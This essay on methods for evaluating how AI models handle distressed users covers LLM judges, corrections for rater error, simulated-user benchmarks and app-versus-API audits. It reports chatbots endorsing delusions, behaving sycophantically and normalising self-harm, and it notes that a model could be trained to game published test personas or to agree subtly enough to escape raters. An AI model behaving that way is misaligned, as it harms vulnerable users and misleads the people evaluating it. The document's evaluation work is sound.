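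Developers can still borrow the idea of rating direction separately from technique. For conversations about distress, they could rate how far each reply strengthens a belief that the facts don't support. They should also rate how far it comforts the user, offers new angles or raises unfounded doubt, and treat the number of reflections as a description of style.

### What an LLM judge can rate reliably

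Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how well LLMs judge supportive replies. Three experts, crowd workers and three LLMs rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions drawn from four sets of criteria.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers. Agreement on individual questions varied much more.

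| What the listener did | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd workers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validated emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissed emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini's figures are slightly inflated. Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which evens out individual differences, while the experts' own figures compare one expert with another.

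Gemini was very good at detecting encouragement to say more, which is usually visible as a question. It was poor at detecting dismissal, so a developer who uses an LLM judge to check for overcorrection could miss that an assistant has started dismissing users. None of the 21 questions covers whether the listener confirmed an unsupported claim, so a judge that can detect validation may still be unable to detect endorsement.

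Reliability also varies with the judge and the conversations. Aquilina and colleagues used four of the same questions in their study of delusions, with a Qwen model as the judge. Its agreement with human raters was 0.72 to 0.82 on safety but only 0.33 on encouraging the person to say more, compared with 0.86 for Gemini. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.39), so these conversations were probably harder to rate. A developer therefore has to check a judge on the kind of conversation it will rate.

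The choice of statistic matters too. Many developers report F1, an accuracy score that combines missed cases and false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100, depending on where they split the seven-point scale into "yes" and "no". Results are much harder to misread when they show how well experts agree with each other alongside how well the judge agrees with the experts.

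Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the listener said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has, but one crowd worker called it validation.

The experts weren't necessarily closer to what the person felt, though. For six of the questions, the people who had described a problem also rated the reply they got, and their ratings matched the crowd workers' (0.33) better than the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that these people and the crowd workers were both being generous, but an expert's rating still can't replace asking the person.

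### How rater errors hide a real difference

Endorsement is especially easy to miss. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study caught only 60% of the endorsing behaviours that both experts found. Suppose raters who are equally good at catching endorsement compare two versions of an assistant. They flag 60% of the replies that endorse (their sensitivity) and clear 86% of the replies that don't (their specificity), wrongly flagging the other 14%.

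| Out of 1,000 replies | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that really endorse | 200 | 400 |
| Endorsing replies that raters flag | 120 | 240 |
| Other replies that raters flag by mistake | 112 | 84 |
| Total flagged | 232 (23.2%) | 324 (32.4%) |

Version B endorses twice as often as version A, but a true gap of 20 percentage points looks like a gap of 9.2. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

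**Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For version B, that is (0.324 + 0.86 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.86 − 1), or 0.184 ÷ 0.46, which is 0.40.

The correction can't restore the precision lost to rater error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 40%, a developer would need about 80 replies from each version with perfect raters, but needs about 370 from each with these raters.

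The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of sensitivity. Chi and colleagues' estimate of 60% came from only 30 instances, with a confidence interval of 42% to 75%. Across that interval, an observed rate of 32.4% could mean a true rate anywhere from 30% to 66%. To estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, a developer needs around 90 replies that experts agree are endorsing.

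A worse problem arises when the raters' accuracy differs between versions. Suppose version B has learned to agree more subtly, with lines such as "You're finally seeing what she's like", and raters now catch only 30% of its endorsements. They would flag 20.4% of its replies, compared with 23.2% for version A. Version B would appear better even though it endorses twice as often, and the old correction would make it look better still. Developers should have experts code a fresh sample from every new version, particularly after training against the same judge.

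### Long conversations with simulated users

Coding single replies can't reveal whether an assistant notices that a conversation has stopped progressing, so developers usually need a simulated user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes one such test, by the researcher Sam Paech. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which the mental health company Spring Health built to test responses to suicide risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on clinician-designed role plays from the company mpathic. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner, in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*.

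| Test | Users | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | One trusting "seeker", played by Kimi K2 | 30 conversations of 20 turns | At launch in August 2025, above 86 points for GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| VERA-MH | 100 personas, 90 of them with some suicide risk | Two conversations each, of up to 30 turns | In May 2026, separate ratings on five dimensions for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 |
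| Mpathic's suicide benchmark | Role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians | 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns | In May 2026, the highest score of six models for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Replika test | Nine personas with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or an incel identity | 1,674 exchanges in 25 scenarios | 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful |

An assistant's average rate of harmful replies can hide higher rates on particular topics. Replika's rate rose to 62.5% when personas with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten. Curiosity and caring made up about 60% of the emotions in its replies, and disapproval was almost absent. Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika often mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm, food restriction and violent fantasies.

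VERA-MH comes closest to separating comfort from harmful agreement, though only for suicide risk. Its most serious rating for an unsupportive conversation covers both dismissing someone and overvalidating them in a way that could reinforce harm. An LLM judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most dangerous behaviour in each dimension. It moves to the next dimension as soon as it finds a failure, so developers can see what went wrong. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one model costs about $220.

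In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the judge against six clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. This is encouraging, but the clinicians and most of the researchers worked for the company that built the test, so outside clinicians should repeat the check.

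The simulated users are less convincing. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions and told the simulated users to end the conversation once they expected nothing more useful from it. Many people may do this, but someone who is ruminating tends to keep talking.

Clinicians found the simulated users' symptoms mostly realistic and their writing style somewhat realistic. The preprint of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that the users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only a minority of the time, though mismatches were usually off by one category. Axios reports that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, so an assistant will look safer than it is if simulated users are more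 open than real ones.

Juneja and Lomidze had their personas fill in standard questionnaires, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. This is weak evidence of realism, since a model given a description of a depressed person can easily produce answers that fit.

Results also depend on which character the simulated user plays. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of personas. Developers therefore need to simulate many kinds of user, including boring, guarded and irritable ones, and should have the judge score the same conversations more than once. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes repeated scoring and two other useful checks: resampling the results to see how much they vary, and having experts review the scenarios,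 conversations and verdicts.

### Pairs that neither constant agreement nor constant challenge can pass

Most of these tests mainly measure unsafe replies, so an assistant that challenges everyone could do well on many of them. A fairer test would use pairs of conversations that look alike, where reflection is the right response in only one.

| What the two conversations share | A reflection is right | A reflection is wrong |
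|---|---|---|
| The sixth message about a father's death | Each message adds a memory of him. | The person has asked "Why didn't I visit more?" four times and added nothing. A concrete question might help. |
| Fear about a headache | The person repeats a question that the assistant has fully answered. Naming the fear is better than answering again. | The headache has suddenly become the worst of the person's life. They need urgent medical care. |
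| "They'd be better off without me" | The person is talking about a pub quiz team. | The person is talking about their children. The assistant should ask about suicide. |
| A partner who looked at the person's phone | It happened once, and the person is working out how they feel. | The partner reads every message and stops them seeing friends. The assistant should say that this is controlling. |

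The assistant should respond to repeated messages with a new question in the bereavement pair but with a reflection in the headache pair. It therefore can't pass by always intervening when messages repeat.

An assistant should pass a pair only if it handles both conversations well. An assistant that always reflects or always challenges would get half the conversations right but pass no pairs. One that chose at random between reflecting and challenging would pass a quarter of the pairs. One that was right 80% of the time, independently in each conversation, would pass 64%.

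The paired conversations that Aquilina and colleagues built are a good model. Both versions in a pair opened with the same turns, but only one included a delusion. The researchers also varied how quickly the distress grew, to see whether the pace affected the replies. Talk of suicide or other harm always came in the last four turns, though, so developers should also vary when danger appears. Two clinically trained raters checked the simulated messages. Their agreement with the intended labels was 0.81 for the level of distress but 0.57 for the presence of a delusion, so even a deliberate difference isn't always clear to readers. Developers should have counsellors read each pair without knowing the intended answer, and drop the pairs on which they disagree.

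Developers also have to decide how freely the simulated user may respond. If it reacts to every reply, the two conversations soon differ in more than the one intended detail. If it follows a script, its messages may not make sense after what the assistant has just said, which is why VERA-MH doesn't use scripts. One compromise is to supply both sides of the first ten turns as a fixed transcript and judge the assistant's next reply. The simulated user can then respond freely for another ten turns while the judge looks for warning signs of co-rumination.

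The judge should score only the assistant's side, because a change in the simulated user's distress shows how one language model continues a conversation and may be weak evidence of how people would react. Developers should also keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well with VERA-MH's published personas.

### Testing the product that people use

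Researchers usually test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but most people use an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared conversations in the ChatGPT app with conversations through the API. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, about conspiracies, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience, and had Kimi K2 play the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. For the app, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the reply back.

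Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and escalation, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to help. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, but the difference was smaller. Klem and Peters also found that apps were usually more sycophantic than APIs. Testing through the API can therefore understate how much harmful behaviour users will see in the app.

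In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often on average, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased throughout and peaked near the end. The simulated user tended to become more deluded as the conversation went on, so GPT-5's pattern is much better, which a developer couldn't see from the averages alone.

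Two conversations can also have the same average level of agreement but end very differently. One assistant might agree with all of someone's claims at the start and none by the end, while another does the reverse and leaves the person with their suspicions confirmed. Developers should plot each behaviour turn by turn and look at the worst conversations separately.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Spiral-Bench's own test of GPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same opening messages and the same API name, and found more helpful behaviour than harmful. Testing can still catch a bad version before release, so they go too far in concluding that such changes make attention to safety benchmarks "practically for naught". But results should include the test date, and developers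 should repeat the test after every update to the model or the app's instructions.

With only 14 conversations per condition, a few unusual ones could shift the audit's averages. The two graders' agreement on individual behaviours was modest (a correlation of 0.41). Kimi K2 was also sometimes implausible as a user. In one conversation it claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 went along with it.

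The researchers also used temporary chats, so ChatGPT had no memory of earlier conversations. To test for co-rumination, auditors would have to leave memory on and bring back the same complaint over several evenings, sometimes in a new chat. Juneja and Lomidze did part of this by having 40 friendly exchanges with each Replika account before raising the risky topics. VERA-MH assesses only the model's text, so auditors should also record other parts of the app's response, such as pop-up messages and transfers to a human. Companies can run all these tests on internal copies of their apps. Outside researchers will have to copy and paste messages until companies offer an API that behaves as the app does.

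### A trial with four kinds of reply

Only a study of people can show whether any of this reduces rumination. Chatbot trials so far have not settled the central question. A new trial could recruit people who keep returning to a painful problem and randomly assign each of them to one of four versions of an assistant.

| Group | Typical reply to "She has never cared about me" |
|---|---|
| Reflection only | "You were hoping she'd call, and it hurt when she didn't." |
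| Reframing only | "Could there be another reason why she didn't call?" |
| Both | "It hurt when she didn't call. Could there be another reason?" |
| Neutral control | "Thanks, I've read that. Please go on." |

All four versions should use the same model and safety checks, write replies of similar length and tell people they are talking to an AI. The researchers should code a sample of conversations to confirm that the versions actually differed, since a model told only to reflect may still give advice.

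A fifth group whose assistant agreed with every accusation would be hard to justify. But the researchers can look for conversations in which the assistant endorsed an accusation, and check whether the people in them had worse outcomes. That comparison would be weaker evidence than the randomised ones because people with the firmest grievances may attract the most agreement.

Participants should be free to use the assistant as often as they like for two weeks, because researchers can't tell from a single session whether someone comes back to the same complaint every night. Participants should rate their distress before and after each conversation. The main outcome should be rumination four weeks after they start, and researchers should measure it again at three months. Researchers should also ask about sleep, work, time with other people, and whether the person has made a decision about the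 problem. They shouldn't count any particular decision, such as calling the sister, as a success.

If reflection alone gives the most relief on the night of the conversation but leaves people ruminating more a month later, that would strongly support the concern about mirroring. If people in that group ruminate less than the controls, developers could worry less about adding something beyond reflection to every conversation. The researchers must follow up everyone, including people who quit after one session, or the results will describe only those who liked their version of the assistant.

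The number of people depends on the smallest difference the trial needs to detect. For two equal groups:

**People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the difference between groups, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the trial would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. Adding validation to reframing reduced anger by an extra 0.19 standard deviations in Li and Shih's experiment. With *d* = 0.19, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0361, or about 434 people per group.

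| What the trial has to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.19 between two groups | 434 | 1,736 |
| The same, if a third of people drop out | About 650 | About 2,600 |
| A difference of 0.10 between two groups | About 1,570 | About 6,300 |
| A change of 0.19 in the effect of reframing when the assistant also reflects | About 870 | About 3,500 |

The larger numbers may be more realistic, because Li and Shih measured anger immediately after the conversation, and differences usually shrink over the following weeks. But if reflection and reframing work independently, researchers can compare everyone who received reframing with everyone who didn't, which would require only about 217 people per group. They should choose the main comparison in advance, because four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and one could look significant by chance.

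These numbers would be large for a psychotherapy trial, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many quickly. It should have independent researchers analyse the results.

A finding of no significant difference wouldn't prove that reflection alone is harmless. Before the trial, the researchers should state how large an increase in rumination would matter. They could call reflection alone acceptable only if the confidence interval rules out an increase that large.

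### Stopping rules and privacy

The trial needs one set of rules for protecting individuals and another for stopping a whole group. If someone mentions suicide, violence or signs of psychosis, the assistant should drop its assigned style and ask about safety directly, and a clinician should contact the person the same day. A short weekly questionnaire can identify people who are getting worse without saying so in the chat. The researchers should keep collecting data on anyone who leaves their group for these reasons, since excluding them from the analysis would hide the harm.

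An independent committee should compare the groups at set points and be able to close one. It can reasonably close a group on weaker evidence of harm than it would need to declare a benefit. It needs a stricter threshold for declaring early success, because checking five times for a benefit at the usual 5% threshold would carry about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. People in a group that closes may have come to rely on the assistant, so they need another source of support before they lose access to it.

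Conversations like these contain very private things, and removing names isn't enough to make them anonymous. A story about a sister, a house sale and a birthday song could identify a family to anyone who knows them, and the sister hasn't agreed to take part. Researchers should store conversations separately from contact details, run the LLM judge on their own secure system, and delete the text once they have coded and checked it. They should publish scores, and use invented examples instead of real quotations.

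Participants should be able to agree to the trial without letting the company train future models on what they wrote, and to delete a conversation later without explaining why. Follow-up phone notifications should say only that a survey is ready. Many people who confide in a chatbot have told nobody else, and a notification that reads "Are you still upset about your sister?" could reveal the problem to whoever is sitting next to them.
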